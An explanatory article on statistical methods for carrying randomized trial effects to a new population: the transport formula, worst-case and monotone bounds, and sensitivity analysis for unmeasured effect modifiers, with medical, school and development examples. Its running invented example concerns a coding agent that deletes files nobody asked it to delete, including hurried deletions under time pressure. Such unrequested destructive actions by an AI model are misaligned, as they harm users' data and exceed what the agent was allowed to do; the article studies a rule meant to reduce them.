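# Sensitivity analysis and bounds for treatment effects carried to a new population

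## Carrying a treatment effect to a new population

Sensitivity analysis for transported treatment effects is a family of statistical methods for working out how wrong a study's result could be when it is applied to a group the study didn't cover. These methods are often needed because the people in a trial may respond differently from the people who matter for the decision. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (Asiaee, Pal and Huling, 2026) gives two examples. A drug company runs its trial at urban academic hospitals and then sells the drug nationwide. A software firm tests a feature on power users who opted into a beta program and then releases it to everyone.

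The trial population is the group in which researchers assigned the treatment at random. The target population is the group to which somebody wants to apply the result. Medical researchers have worked for years on methods for carrying results from one to the other, but when Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026) wrote *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, they knew of no use of these methods in software engineering. Authors disagree about where "generalizing" a result ends and "transporting" it begins. The calculations are nearly the same, so "transport" here covers both.

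### What randomization protects

Every unit in a study (a patient, a school, a task) has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody observes because each unit either gets the treatment or goes without. A study can usually estimate at most an average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over a stated population. Because the average is defined over a particular population, it can differ in another population even if no unit's response to the treatment changes.

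Inside the trial, randomization compensates for the missing outcomes. If a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, the treated and untreated groups are alike on average, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. Without randomization, the comparison may be confounded, meaning that some factor influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately silly example in which people with more bookshelves have less gum disease, because richer people have both more bookshelves and better dental care. Assigning bookshelves at random would show that they don't prevent gum disease.

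Randomization assigns treatment only among people who have already entered the trial. Before that, investigators write the eligibility criteria and invite some of the eligible people, and some of those invited agree to take part. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) points out that each of these steps can make the participants differ from the population of interest.

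Whether that matters depends on effect modifiers, the variables whose values change the size or sign of the treatment effect. Frattini and colleagues give the example of generative AI in code review, where an inexperienced reviewer may gain a lot from the AI's suggestions and an experienced one may find them trivial. Students are much easier to recruit than senior engineers, but an experiment made up mostly of students would overstate the benefit for the profession. Randomization within the experiment would not correct this, because the error is not in the comparison between students with and without AI. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) makes the same distinction in its *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*. In its example, an exposure triples the rate of a disease in men and raises it by half in women. The guidance calls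 such modification "entirely different from confounding", because confounding is a flaw in the comparison, while effect modification is a property of the treatment and remains even in a perfect trial.

### An invented example

Suppose the developers of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software on its own, test a rule in its instructions that requires it to ask before deleting files. They run the agent on 2,000 tasks and randomly assign the rule to 1,000 of them. The outcome is whether the agent deletes a file that nobody asked it to delete. The example and its numbers are invented, and later calculations reuse them.

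| | Deletions without the rule | Deletions with the rule | Effect | Share of trial tasks | Share of deployment tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 10% | 4% | −0.06 | 80% | 40% |
| Long tasks | 30% | 15% | −0.15 | 20% | 60% |

Over the whole trial, unrequested deletions fall from 14% of tasks to 6.2%, an effect of −0.078. But the developers want to know the effect in deployment, where long tasks are three times as common as in the trial.

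Task length is an effect modifier, but its direction depends on the scale. The rule has a larger effect on long tasks when the effect is measured as a difference, but a smaller one when it is measured as a ratio, since the rule removes 60% of the deletions on short tasks and only 50% on long ones. A variable can also modify the effect on one scale and not on another. In an example from *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, treatment raises the outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The difference is 5 in both groups, while the ratio is 2 in the first and 1.33 in the second. Which variables matter therefore depends on how the effect is measured. According to *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an analyst estimating a difference in risk needs to adjust only for variables that both modify the difference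 and have different distributions in the two populations. All effects below are differences.

### The transport assumption and the formula

S = 1 denotes the trial and S = 0 the target. X denotes the measured covariates (in the example, only task length), A the treatment and Y the outcome. The analyst usually has X, A and Y from the trial but only X from the target.

The transport assumption is that, among units with the same measured covariates, potential outcomes have the same distribution in the trial and the target. In the example, this means the agent would delete files as often on long deployment tasks as on long trial tasks, both with the rule and without it, and likewise for short tasks. A second condition, overlap, requires that every kind of unit in the target also had a chance of being in the trial.

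The formula follows in a few steps. The mean outcome in the target under treatment a is an average over covariate groups:

E[Y(a) | S = 0] = Σₓ E[Y(a) | X = x, S = 0] · P(X = x | S = 0)

This much is arithmetic. The analyst knows the second factor, the target's covariate mix, but has no observations for the first. The transport assumption allows a swap of S = 0 for S = 1 in that first factor, and overlap guarantees that there is something to swap in. Randomization then permits one more replacement, of the trial's potential outcomes by the observed mean among trial units that received treatment a. Doing this for a = 1 and a = 0 and subtracting gives

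transported effect = Σₓ τ(x) · P(X = x | S = 0)

where τ(x) is the difference in mean outcome between treated and untreated trial units with covariates x. The transported effect is a weighted average: the effects come from the trial and the weights from the target. In the example it is 0.4 × (−0.06) + 0.6 × (−0.15) = −0.114, with deletions falling from 22% to 10.6%.

Anyone with the data can compute this number, but it equals the target effect only if the transport assumption and overlap hold. Dahabreh and colleagues note that the transport assumption can be weakened. The two populations need only have equal mean outcomes within covariate groups, not equal outcome distributions. If only the treatment effects are equal within covariate groups, the −0.114 still holds, but the 22% and 10.6% used to calculate it may not.

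Overlap, too, is needed only for effect modifiers. Degtiar and Rose (2023), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, imagine a cancer trial with no African American patients and a clinic that has many. This gap is a problem only if race modifies the drug's effect, in which case the trial contains no information about the effect in those patients and reweighting cannot create any. In the invented example, overlap holds but is thin, because only 200 long tasks in each arm of the trial have to represent 60% of deployment.

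There are two main ways to estimate the transported effect. Outcome modeling fits a model in each arm of the trial that predicts outcomes from covariates, then averages the predictions over the target's covariates. Reweighting adjusts how much each trial unit counts so that the trial's covariate mix matches the target's. For example, a short task might count half as much and a long task three times as much.

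With one yes-or-no covariate, outcome modeling and reweighting give the same answer. With several covariates, they can differ a good deal in precision. Dahabreh and colleagues simulated cohorts of 2,000 people with about 200 of them in the trial. The trial's own estimate overshot the target effect by 0.77, while outcome modeling and reweighting were both close to unbiased. The variance was 0.08 for outcome modeling, 4.45 for simple reweighting, and 1.13 for reweighting with weights scaled to a fixed sum. Frattini and colleagues found a similar pattern in 50 simulated code-review experiments. In both simulations, the analysts had measured every modifier that mattered. The results show that the formula works when this assumption is true, but they give no evidence that it is true in any particular study.

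Dahabreh and colleagues applied the methods to a trial of coronary artery surgery in which 780 eligible patients had agreed to randomization and 1,319 had declined. Among participants with complete records, surgery lowered ten-year mortality by 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.7 points lower to 2.7 points higher. For the patients who declined, the transported reduction was between 1.3 and 1.9 points, depending on the method. The figures are close because the two groups were similar on the seven covariates in the models, which did not include patients' reasons for declining.

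### How the assumption fails

Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, name three mechanisms. The one that gets most of the attention is an unmeasured effect modifier whose distribution differs between trial and target. For a heart drug, this could be a genetic variant that affects metabolism, or how faithfully patients take their pills. For the coding agent, it could be whether a person is available to answer its questions. If someone was always available in the trial but often nobody is in deployment, a long task in the trial and a long task in deployment with the same X are not really the same kind of task.

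The treatment itself may also take a different form in the new population. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which can mean three months or one week, exclusive or supplemented. In the trial of the rule, the sentence about deletions might stand alone at the top of the agent's instructions, while in deployment it might be the fortieth item in a long list. Trials also add extras to the treatment, such as closer monitoring and counseling. In *Comparing randomized trials*, Chiu and Dahabreh (2026) call the results of these extras trial engagement effects and show that they can lead two trials to different results even when the usual conditions for transport hold. The extras distort the estimated effect unless they shift the treated and untreated outcomes by the same amount.

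The remaining mechanism is interference, where the treatment of one unit changes the outcome of another. Suppose every agent in a company follows the rule in deployment. Questions pile up, nobody answers for an hour, and some agents delete without an answer. This problem would not arise in a trial that applied the rule to a few tasks at a time, so the developers could not detect it by recording more covariates.

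Degtiar and Rose place different treatment versions and interference under a separate assumption, which is strictly speaking correct. The distinction makes little difference in the data, because whichever mechanism is at work, units with the same covariates and treatment have different outcomes in the trial and the target population.

### Why the available data cannot test it

If the transport assumption holds, the rule changes the deletion rate in deployment by −0.114. But it is also possible that nobody is around to answer questions during long deployment tasks, and that the rule has no effect on those tasks. Its effect in deployment would then be 0.4 × (−0.06) + 0.6 × 0 = −0.024. Both scenarios would produce the same trial results and the same 40:60 mix of tasks in deployment, so no statistical test on the developers' data can tell them apart.

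The developers may have deployment logs from before the rule existed, which would help a little. Degtiar and Rose describe comparing outcomes in the target population with those of reweighted trial units on the same treatment. The trial implies that 22% of deployment tasks without the rule should end in an unrequested deletion. If the rate in the logs is 35%, something is wrong, though the mismatch alone would not explain why. If it is 22%, the assumption looks fine for tasks without the rule but is as uncertain as before for tasks with it, since the check cannot detect whether the rule fails on long tasks.

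Suppose next that some customers in the target had already switched the rule on themselves. We would then have treated outcomes from the target, but careful customers may be more likely to switch the rule on, which would reintroduce confounding. According to *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025), the transport assumption and the assumption of no confounding have a testable implication only together. A failed test shows that at least one of them is false, but not which one.

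### Two kinds of uncertainty

With 1,000 tasks per arm, the 95% sampling interval around the transported effect runs from about −0.163 to −0.065. It is nearly twice as wide as the interval around the trial's own effect (about −0.104 to −0.052) because the few long tasks now get most of the weight. This is sampling error, so a larger trial would reduce it. With 100,000 tasks per arm, the interval would shrink to about −0.119 to −0.109.

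The second world's value of −0.024 lies outside both intervals. If the developers live in that world, the larger trial has made them more confident in a wrong answer. This is an identification problem, because even unlimited data of this kind are compatible with more than one value of the target effect. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes sampling uncertainty from identification problems and holds that identification problems are often the dominant difficulty. Manski calls the habit of extrapolating on untenable assumptions "wishful extrapolation".

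Reducing identification uncertainty requires a different kind of information. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) makes this point about missing data in general, which includes treated outcomes in a target population. The new information can be different data, such as a small randomized test in deployment itself, or an assumption. Assumptions are dangerously easy to make, and Dominitz and Manski repeat Manski's older principle that conclusions lose credibility as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

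Adamson and colleagues, in guidance endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, advise researchers not to transport an effect when they cannot reasonably defend the key assumptions. This is a good reason not to publish −0.114 as if it were a measurement. Developers who must decide about the rule this month will find the advice harder to follow, but they can replace the transport assumption with bounds on the effect.

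## Worst-case bounds and the assumptions that narrow them

Without the transport assumption, the developers of the coding agent don't know how often deployment tasks would end in an unrequested deletion, either with the rule or without it. Both rates are proportions, so they lie between 0 and 1. Manski built a method on this kind of limit, for missing data in 1989 and for treatment effects in 1990. The analyst replaces every unobserved mean with its lowest possible value, then with its highest, and checks how much the answer changes. The analyst then adds assumptions one at a time.

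*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) shows a short way to calculate the bounds for yes-or-no outcomes. A population mean is a weighted average of group means, and the analyst has observed only some of them. The analyst keeps the observed means and the weights, and sets each unobserved mean to 0 or 1. The lower bound on the effect is the smallest possible mean with treatment minus the largest possible mean without it, and the upper bound is the largest possible mean with treatment minus the smallest possible mean without it. The method fails for an outcome with no floor or ceiling, because an unobserved mean could then take any value.

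The result is the identified set, which contains every value of the target effect compatible with unlimited data and the stated assumptions. Bounds are sharp if they are the narrowest that the data and assumptions allow. For a difference between two proportions, [−2, 2] would be correct but not sharp. To prove sharpness, one shows that each value in the interval is the effect in some possible world that would produce the same data.

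### How much of the target the trial covers

Deployment lies wholly outside the developers' trial. Both means are unknown, so all they can say is

−1 ≤ target effect ≤ 1

This formula does not use the trial's 2,000 tasks. Without an assumption that links those tasks to deployment tasks, the developers learn nothing from the trial about the effect in deployment.

In a nested design, the trial's units are themselves part of the target. If they make up a share p of it, randomization identifies their average effect, τ_trial, and only the effect on the remaining 1 − p is unknown:

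p·τ_trial − (1 − p) ≤ target effect ≤ p·τ_trial + (1 − p)

The interval's width is 2(1 − p), where p is the share of the population of interest that the trial covers. If the developers' trial tasks made up 5% of that population, the trial's effect of −0.078 would give an interval of [−0.954, 0.946]. The tasks would have to make up about 93% of the population for the interval to exclude zero.

A trial may also cover most kinds of unit in the target and miss some entirely, so that overlap fails. Let s be the share of the target with no counterpart in the trial. The analyst can keep the transport assumption for the rest, whose transported effect is τ_covered, and assume nothing about the uncovered share:

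(1 − s)·τ_covered − s ≤ target effect ≤ (1 − s)·τ_covered + s

Suppose that a tenth of deployment tasks involve live databases, which the developers kept out of the trial, and that the other nine tenths have the usual mix of 40% short and 60% long tasks. The interval is then 0.9 × (−0.114) ± 0.1, or about [−0.203, −0.003]. The rule still reduces deletions, but the upper end of the interval is close to zero. The interval would include zero if the uncovered share rose to about 10.2%. In general, this tipping point is |τ_covered| / (1 + |τ_covered|), so the smaller the covered effect, the smaller the uncovered share at which the interval reaches zero.

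This is the nested formula with p = 1 − s, but the evidence is weaker because the known part depends on the transport assumption, whereas randomization supports that part in a nested design. If the assumption is wrong for the nine tenths, the interval can miss the true effect.

### Untreated outcomes from the target

Logs from before the rule existed can provide one of the two unknowns, the rate of unrequested deletions without the rule. If that rate is 22% of deployment tasks, the effect is the unknown rate with the rule minus 0.22, so it lies in [−0.22, 0.78].

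The width falls from 2 to 1 whatever the deletion rate in the logs, but the rate determines where the interval sits. The rule cannot prevent more deletions than occur, so it could lower the rate by at most 22 percentage points, but it could raise it by as much as 78. The limit on benefit can be useful on its own when the outcome is rare. If only 1% of tasks ended in an unrequested deletion, no rule could lower the rate by more than one point, and a burdensome rule might not be worth a trial.

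Logs also narrow the bounds when overlap fails. If the database tasks have a deletion rate of 22% without the rule, the effect on them lies in [−0.22, 0.78] instead of [−1, 1]. The interval for all of deployment then narrows from [−0.203, −0.003] to about [−0.125, −0.025], and the uncovered share could rise to about 12.8% before the interval included zero.

### Monotone response

Monotone response is the assumption that the treatment can change outcomes in only one direction, which is the same for every unit. For the coding agent, this means the rule may prevent a deletion or make no difference on a given task, but it never causes a deletion. Together with the logs, the assumption bounds the rule's effect to [−0.22, 0].

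The bounds no longer include any harm, even though the developers have not yet used their trial. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that monotone response can narrow the bounds on a mean even when nobody received the treatment in question, where worst-case bounds are uninformative.

The justification for monotone response has to come from knowing how the treatment works. The assumption covers every task, so the developers need to rule out every way the permission rule could cause an unrequested deletion. Asking for permission seems unlikely to cause one directly, but a longer list of instructions might make the agent more likely to overlook another instruction, such as a ban on clearing shared folders. The trial could refute monotone response if deletions were more common with the rule in some group of tasks. It couldn't confirm the assumption, because a rule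 that prevents ten deletions and causes four has the same average effect as one that prevents six and causes none.

Under this assumption alone, the interval always includes zero, so no amount of logging can show that the rule does any good.

### Monotone selection and bounded variation

Monotone selection assumes that, under the same treatment, outcomes in one population are on average at least as high as those of comparable units in the other. *Bounding Approaches for Generalization* (Chan, 2017) considers the case where outcomes in the population are no higher than in the sample. This would be reasonable if well-run schools are more likely to volunteer for a study.

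The developers might argue that deployment is messier than the trial, so deletions are at least as common there as on trial tasks of the same length. The deletion rate in deployment is then at least 10.6% with the rule and at least 22% without it. On its own, this assumption only narrows the interval from [−1, 1] to [−0.894, 0.78]. Adding the logs and monotone response narrows it to [−0.114, 0]. The lower end is the transported effect, which was the developers' best guess and is now the largest reduction these assumptions allow.

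Manski and Pepper, in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, found a similar pattern in American wage data. They assumed that people with higher aptitude test scores would earn, on average, at least as much at any given level of schooling as people with lower scores. This assumption alone did little to narrow the bounds on the return to schooling, but combined with monotone response and monotone selection it made them fairly tight.

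Bounded variation assumes that, for units with the same covariates and treatment, the mean outcome differs between trial and target by at most d. This limit is a sensitivity parameter because it cannot be estimated from the trial data. If d is 3 percentage points, the deletion rates in deployment with and without the rule can each differ from their transported values by up to 3 points. The effect then lies within 6 points of the transported effect, in [−0.174, −0.054]. If the rate without the rule is known from the logs to be 22%, only the rate with the rule is uncertain, and the interval narrows to [−0.144, −0.084]. The tipping point, the smallest d at which the interval includes zero, rises from 5.7 to 11.4 points.

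A limit like this needs support from a record of how much outcomes have varied before. If deletion rates on long tasks have never differed by more than three points between customers, that gives some support for a d of three points. But the record covers only tasks without the rule, and the assumption must also hold for tasks with it. Manski and Pepper (2018), in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, formalized bounds on variation across time and place and applied them to gun laws in Virginia, Maryland and Illinois. In the working-paper version, they report that some of the assumptions don't determine even the direction of the effect on crime, while others imply that the laws increase some crimes and decrease others. A middle course is to limit the ratio of outcome probabilities instead of the difference in means, as the outcome-shift limit of Asiaee and colleagues does.

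An analyst with several sources of data can also assume that the mean is the same in all of them and intersect their intervals. In an example from Manski, the records of three clinicians bound a survival probability by [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. If the probability is the same for all three groups of patients, it lies in [0.5, 0.6]. The narrowest interval, [0.4, 0.7], does not affect this result. If the intervals had no point in common, the assumption of a shared probability would be false, so this is one of the few assumptions here that data can refute.

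### Fifty-six schools in Indiana

*Partially Identified Treatment Effects for Generalizability* (Chan, 2016) applies most of these steps to an educational trial whose schools were all part of the target population. In the 2009–10 school year, 56 Indiana schools volunteered to try a new assessment system, and 34 were randomly assigned to receive it. Their pupils took four diagnostic tests, and their teachers got online reports on the results. The outcome was whether a school counted as passing on the state exam. The target population was the state's 1,029 schools with a fourth grade, and the trial included about 5% of them.

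For English, the bounds from randomization alone are [−0.93, 0.96]. Chan argues that schools outside the trial carried on as usual, so state records show their untreated outcomes. This assumption narrows the bounds to [−0.89, 0.54], a width of 1.43. However, the calculation treats only half of those outcomes as known, as if the other half of the schools had been randomly assigned to the new system. By Chan's argument all of them are known, and using them all would reduce the width to about 0.95.

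Bounded variation has a larger effect. If pass rates may differ by up to 0.3 between schools inside and outside the trial, the interval for English without the state records is [−0.31, 0.83]. If they may differ by up to 0.5, it is [−0.69, 0.99]. For math, a limit of 0.1 gives [0.02, 0.40], the only statewide interval under bounded variation that excludes zero.

That result doesn't hold up. Extra data can only shrink an identified set, so adding the state records should give an interval for math inside [0.02, 0.40], but Chan's is [−0.18, 0.11]. Unless there is an error in the calculation, untreated schools outside the trial must differ from the trial's control schools by more than 0.1, which contradicts the assumption that produced the positive finding. Untreated outcomes from the target population are worth collecting for this check, even when they do little to narrow the interval.

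Chan prefers the monotone response assumption for this trial, since a system of diagnostic tests is unlikely to do harm. This gives an interval of [0, 0.97] in both subjects. Chan also reports [0, 0.02] and uses it to rule out large effects. But the upper end of 0.02 comes from filling in the unobserved outcomes with the value that makes the interval narrowest. A worst-case bound has to use the value that makes it widest, so large effects remain possible.

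None of the intervals accounts for sampling error. For the group of schools least like the trial's participants, bounded variation with a limit of 0.1 gives a math effect of [0.30, 0.70]. That group had only one treated school and one control school, which is too few for the interval to be credible.

### From León to urban Mexico, and between Mumbai and Vadodara

Untreated outcomes can also help indirectly. Gechter (2015), in *Generalizing the Results from Social Experiments*, uses the difference in untreated outcomes between the trial and the target population as a sign of how much the two groups differ in unmeasured ways. The method starts by assuming that people with the same covariates and the same untreated outcome respond to treatment in the target population in some way consistent with the trial results.

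Gechter illustrates this with an invented program that pays parents to send their children to school. In the trial, the payment raises enrollment from 1/3 to 2/3. In the target population, half of the children attend without it. Given only that last figure, the worst-case bounds on the effect in the target are [−1/2, 1/2]. Under Gechter's assumption, the effect depends on two rates of attendance with the payment, one among children who would attend without it and one among children who would not. The trial identifies only a weighted average of these rates, because nobody observes the same child both with and without the payment, so the effect in the target can be anything from 0 to 1/4. An effect of 0 requires the payment to cause every child who would otherwise attend to drop out, which is hard to believe. If it causes no child to drop out, the effect is exactly 1/4.

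Real outcomes have more than two values, so Gechter sets a minimum for the rank correlation between a person's outcomes with and without treatment. If the minimum is 1, the treatment leaves everyone's rank unchanged, and the interval shrinks to a point. A lower minimum allows people's ranks to change.

Gechter's first application uses a 2006 experiment in León, Mexico, in which researchers gave male owners of very small businesses transfers worth 1,500 pesos, about $140. Monthly profits rose by roughly 40% of that amount. Gechter used data on 207 owners from the experiment and 903 from a national survey to bound the return in urban Mexico in 2012. Profits without the transfer were similar in the two samples. The average monthly return lies in [0.008, 0.436] with a minimum rank correlation of 0.5 and in [0.077, 0.354] with a minimum of 0.9. Both intervals exclude zero, but after allowing for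 sampling error, Gechter could not rule out a zero return at any correlation, even 1.

Nobody knows the true return in urban Mexico, so Gechter's other application is a better test. An Indian charity ran the same remedial program in Mumbai and Vadodara, with a randomized experiment in each city. The program raised third-graders' math by 0.162 grade levels in Vadodara and by 0.059 in Mumbai. Reweighting the Mumbai results to match Vadodara pupils' starting math levels gave an estimate about 0.08 too low, an error of half the true effect. Gechter's intervals for Vadodara were [−0.145, 0.366] at a minimum correlation of 0.5 and [0.030, 0.287] at 0.9. Both contain the measured effect. But with sampling error included, the intervals exclude zero only if the correlation between a pupil's outcomes with and without the program is above 0.925. It is hard to imagine evidence that would establish so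 precise a claim, because no pupil's outcome is observed both ways.

Overlap failed when Gechter used the Vadodara data to predict the effect in Mumbai. About 2.5% of the Mumbai control pupils had started third grade with third-grade math, and Vadodara had no such pupils. Gechter filled in their unknown treated outcomes with the lowest and highest possible levels, 0 and 3. As a result, the interval for the predicted effect is [0.089, 0.165] even at a correlation of 1, where it would otherwise be a point. Its width of 0.076 is the share of pupils with no counterpart in Vadodara times the range of the outcome. The measured effect of 0.059 is a little below the interval but inside the 95% confidence interval around it.

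Gechter's approach, like any check on untreated outcomes, can't detect differences that affect only treated outcomes. Suppose the coding agent's logs match the trial exactly, with deletions on 10% of short tasks and 30% of long ones. The method then returns −0.114 at any correlation, because the untreated outcomes are the same in the trial and deployment. But the effect could be −0.024, as in the earlier scenario where nobody answers the agent's questions on long tasks.

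### Are the intervals too wide to use?

Statisticians have long complained about the width of worst-case bounds. In 1954, William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similar calculation for surveys with missing answers. By 1977, as Manski recounts, Cochran had decided that the values were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also criticizes worst-case bounds on treatment effects as too wide, because they often include zero.

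Manski replies that the width is informative. In an earlier paper, Manski observes that, with the data held fixed, stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, and sufficiently strong assumptions can produce certainty. They also bring the loss of credibility mentioned earlier, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The difference between a wide interval and a point estimate therefore shows how much of the estimate comes from assumptions. One of Chan's adjusted estimates for English, 0.056 with a standard error of 0.056, comes from the same 56 schools as the interval [−0.93, 0.96].

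*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the bounds. For the coding agent, such a report might look like this:

| What the developers know or assume about deployment | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | [−1, 1] | 2 |
| Logged deletion rate of 22% without the rule | [−0.22, 0.78] | 1 |
| Logs and monotone response | [−0.22, 0] | 0.22 |
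| Logs, monotone response and monotone selection | [−0.114, 0] | 0.114 |
| Logs and bounded variation of 3 points | [−0.144, −0.084] | 0.06 |
| Transport assumption for 90% of tasks, nothing for the rest | [−0.203, −0.003] | 0.2 |
| Transport assumption and overlap throughout | −0.114 | 0 |

The first three rows don't use the trial's results. Those results matter only if an assumption links deployment to the trial, so how well the developers ran the trial is irrelevant to a reader who rejects every such assumption.

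The assumptions in the rows can't all be ranked from weak to strong, because neither monotone response nor bounded variation implies the other. The narrower interval isn't necessarily less credible. Someone who thinks the rule might backfire could still be confident that deletion rates hardly vary between settings. Manski argues that weak assumptions can establish a "domain of consensus" among researchers who disagree about stronger ones. In this example, researchers might agree only on the logged data.

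Manski is right about what the width means, but Cochran's complaint still applies to intervals like [−1, 1], which rule out nothing. Worst-case bounds are more useful when the unknown part of the target is small, as with the 2.5% of pupils in Mumbai, or when the outcome is rare. Even a wide interval can settle a decision if it lies on one side of zero. Developers who accept the logs and assume monotone response know that the rule prevents between none and all of the unrequested deletions, so whether to keep it depends largely on how much trouble the agent's questions cause.

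## When a known modifier was recorded in the trial but not in the target

Worst-case bounds allow for any difference between trial and target, but analysts often have a particular one in mind. Suppose the developers of the coding agent recorded which trial tasks had a tight deadline, and found that the rule worked worse on those tasks. The deployment logs show how long each task was but not whether it had a tight deadline. The developers can use the trial to estimate how much a tight deadline changes the rule's effect, but they don't know how common tight deadlines are in deployment.

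This situation is common because trials usually record more about their participants than surveys and registries record about a whole population. It is also the easiest case to analyze because only one number is missing.

### Error equals strength times imbalance

Call the modifier V, and suppose the transport assumption would hold if V were among the measured covariates. Suppose also that the average effect on units with covariates x and modifier value v is

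τ(x, v) = α(x) + βv

where α(x) is the effect when V is zero and β is the moderation strength, the change in the effect when V rises by one unit.

Without V in the target data, the analyst can only carry over the trial's average effect in each covariate group, which is α(x) + β·E[V | X = x, S = 1]. The true average effect in the same group of the target is α(x) + β·E[V | X = x, S = 0]. Subtracting the first from the second removes α(x) and leaves β times the difference in the modifier's mean. Averaging over the target's covariate mix then gives

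target effect − transported effect = βΔ

The imbalance Δ is the modifier's mean in the target minus its mean in the trial, after adjusting for measured covariates. The error is zero if either β or Δ is zero. Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues (2016) derive the same product of β and Δ from a linear model of the outcome in *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects* (RCT stands for randomized controlled trial).

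The analysis assumes linearity in two ways. First, the treatment effect must change by the same amount, β, with each one-unit increase in V. Otherwise, the modifier's whole distribution matters, not just its mean. A yes-or-no modifier always meets this condition, because a straight line fits any two points. Second, β must be the same in every covariate group, so a deadline must reduce the treatment effect as much on short tasks as on long ones. Statisticians call this the absence of a three-way interaction.

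### Time pressure and the coding agent

In the trial, 10% of short tasks and 10% of long tasks had a tight deadline, which made the rule's effect 0.20 less favorable.

| | Effect without time pressure | Effect under time pressure | Trial average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | −0.08 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
| Long tasks | −0.17 | +0.03 | −0.15 |

The rule increases deletions under time pressure, perhaps because the agent loses time waiting for an answer and then clears files in a hurry. Such an increase would refute monotone response, the assumption that the rule never causes a deletion.

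If a share s of deployment tasks is under time pressure, the imbalance is s − 0.10, and

target effect = −0.114 + 0.20(s − 0.10) = −0.134 + 0.20s

At 40%, the effect is −0.054, less than half the transported effect. The effect reaches zero at 67%, the tipping point, and above that the rule does more harm than good.

Even if the developers know nothing about deadlines in deployment, s must lie between 0 and 1, so the effect lies in [−0.134, 0.066]. For any yes-or-no modifier, the width of this interval is the size of β. Here the width is 0.2, a tenth of the width of the worst-case interval [−1, 1], but to use the narrower interval the developers have to assume that time pressure is the only unmeasured modifier that differs between trial and deployment.

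They could also estimate s directly, which takes no new experiment and no data on deletions. If they checked a random sample of 200 deployment tasks for deadlines, they could estimate a share of 40% to within about 7 percentage points. If β were known, that would determine the effect to within about 0.014.

However, the trial's estimate of β is imprecise because only 100 tasks in each arm were under time pressure. The 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.31. With the transported effect held at −0.114, the tipping point falls to 47% if β is 0.31. If β is 0.09, the rule would reduce deletions even if every deployment task had a deadline.

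A three-way interaction could cause a larger error. Suppose a deadline worsens the effect by 0.15 on short tasks and by 0.40 on long ones, which still averages 0.20 in the trial. If 40% of deployment tasks have deadlines, the effect is −0.024 when the deadlines are spread evenly over short and long tasks, and +0.016 when they all fall on long tasks. The developers would then need to know which tasks have deadlines as well as how many.

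### From a range for the modifier to a range for the effect

Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, give instructions for two methods. The outcome-model method requires the trial's individual records, including the modifier, but only published averages for the target. The analyst fits a regression to the trial data that lets the treatment's effect vary with each modifier. If Z is a modifier recorded in both populations and V is recorded only in the trial, the target effect is

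b₀ + b₁ · (mean of Z in the target) + β · (mean of V in the target)

The analyst gets b₀, b₁ and β from the regression and the mean of Z from the target data, but has to specify a plausible range for the mean of V, ideally from other data or the literature. Because the formula is linear in that mean, the analyst needs only to calculate the effect and its confidence limits at both ends of the range and connect them. Readers can then apply their own beliefs about V to the resulting plot.

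The weighted method first reweights the trial to match the target's mix of measured covariates, then follows the same steps. It usually requires individual records from the target, but it gives some protection against a wrong regression model. In the example where deadlines matter more on long tasks, the unweighted regression would estimate β at about 0.20, and the weighted one at about 0.30, which is the correct average for deployment's mix of tasks. Neither would show whether the deadlines in deployment fall mainly on long tasks. For yes-or-no modifiers, the 2016 paper also offers a method based on weights alone, which takes a separate share for each group and so can account for an uneven spread of deadlines between short and long tasks.

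In simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, the weighted and unweighted methods were both unbiased when the regression model was correct. When the model was wrong about Z, the weighted method did better. When it was wrong about V, the weighted method did better if V and Z were positively correlated and pushed the effect in the same direction. In the 2016 simulations, it did worse if the correlation was negative. Weighting also reduces precision, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 93% to 94% of the time. The 2018 paper recommends the weighted method unless the two give similar estimates, in which case the unweighted results are sufficient.

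### Smokers and HIV patients

The 2016 paper applies both methods to a trial of group counseling and nicotine patches for smokers in treatment for drug or alcohol dependence. Among the 200 participants in the analysis, the program reduced smoking by about ten cigarettes a day. The target population, represented by 934 respondents to a national survey, was American adults who had sought treatment for substance abuse and smoked at least ten cigarettes a day.

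The program worked less well for people with more severe cigarette addiction. Each extra point on a five-point severity scale reduced the benefit by 2.37 cigarettes a day. The trial's average score was 4.05, but the survey hadn't measured severity, so Nguyen and colleagues let the target's average vary from 3 to 5.

| Average severity in the target | Outcome-model estimate (95% interval) | Weighted estimate (95% interval) |
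|---|---|---|
| 3 | −9.87 (−12.51 to −7.23) | −8.36 (−12.50 to −4.23) |
| 5 | −5.13 (−7.98 to −2.28) | −4.83 (−8.76 to −0.90) |

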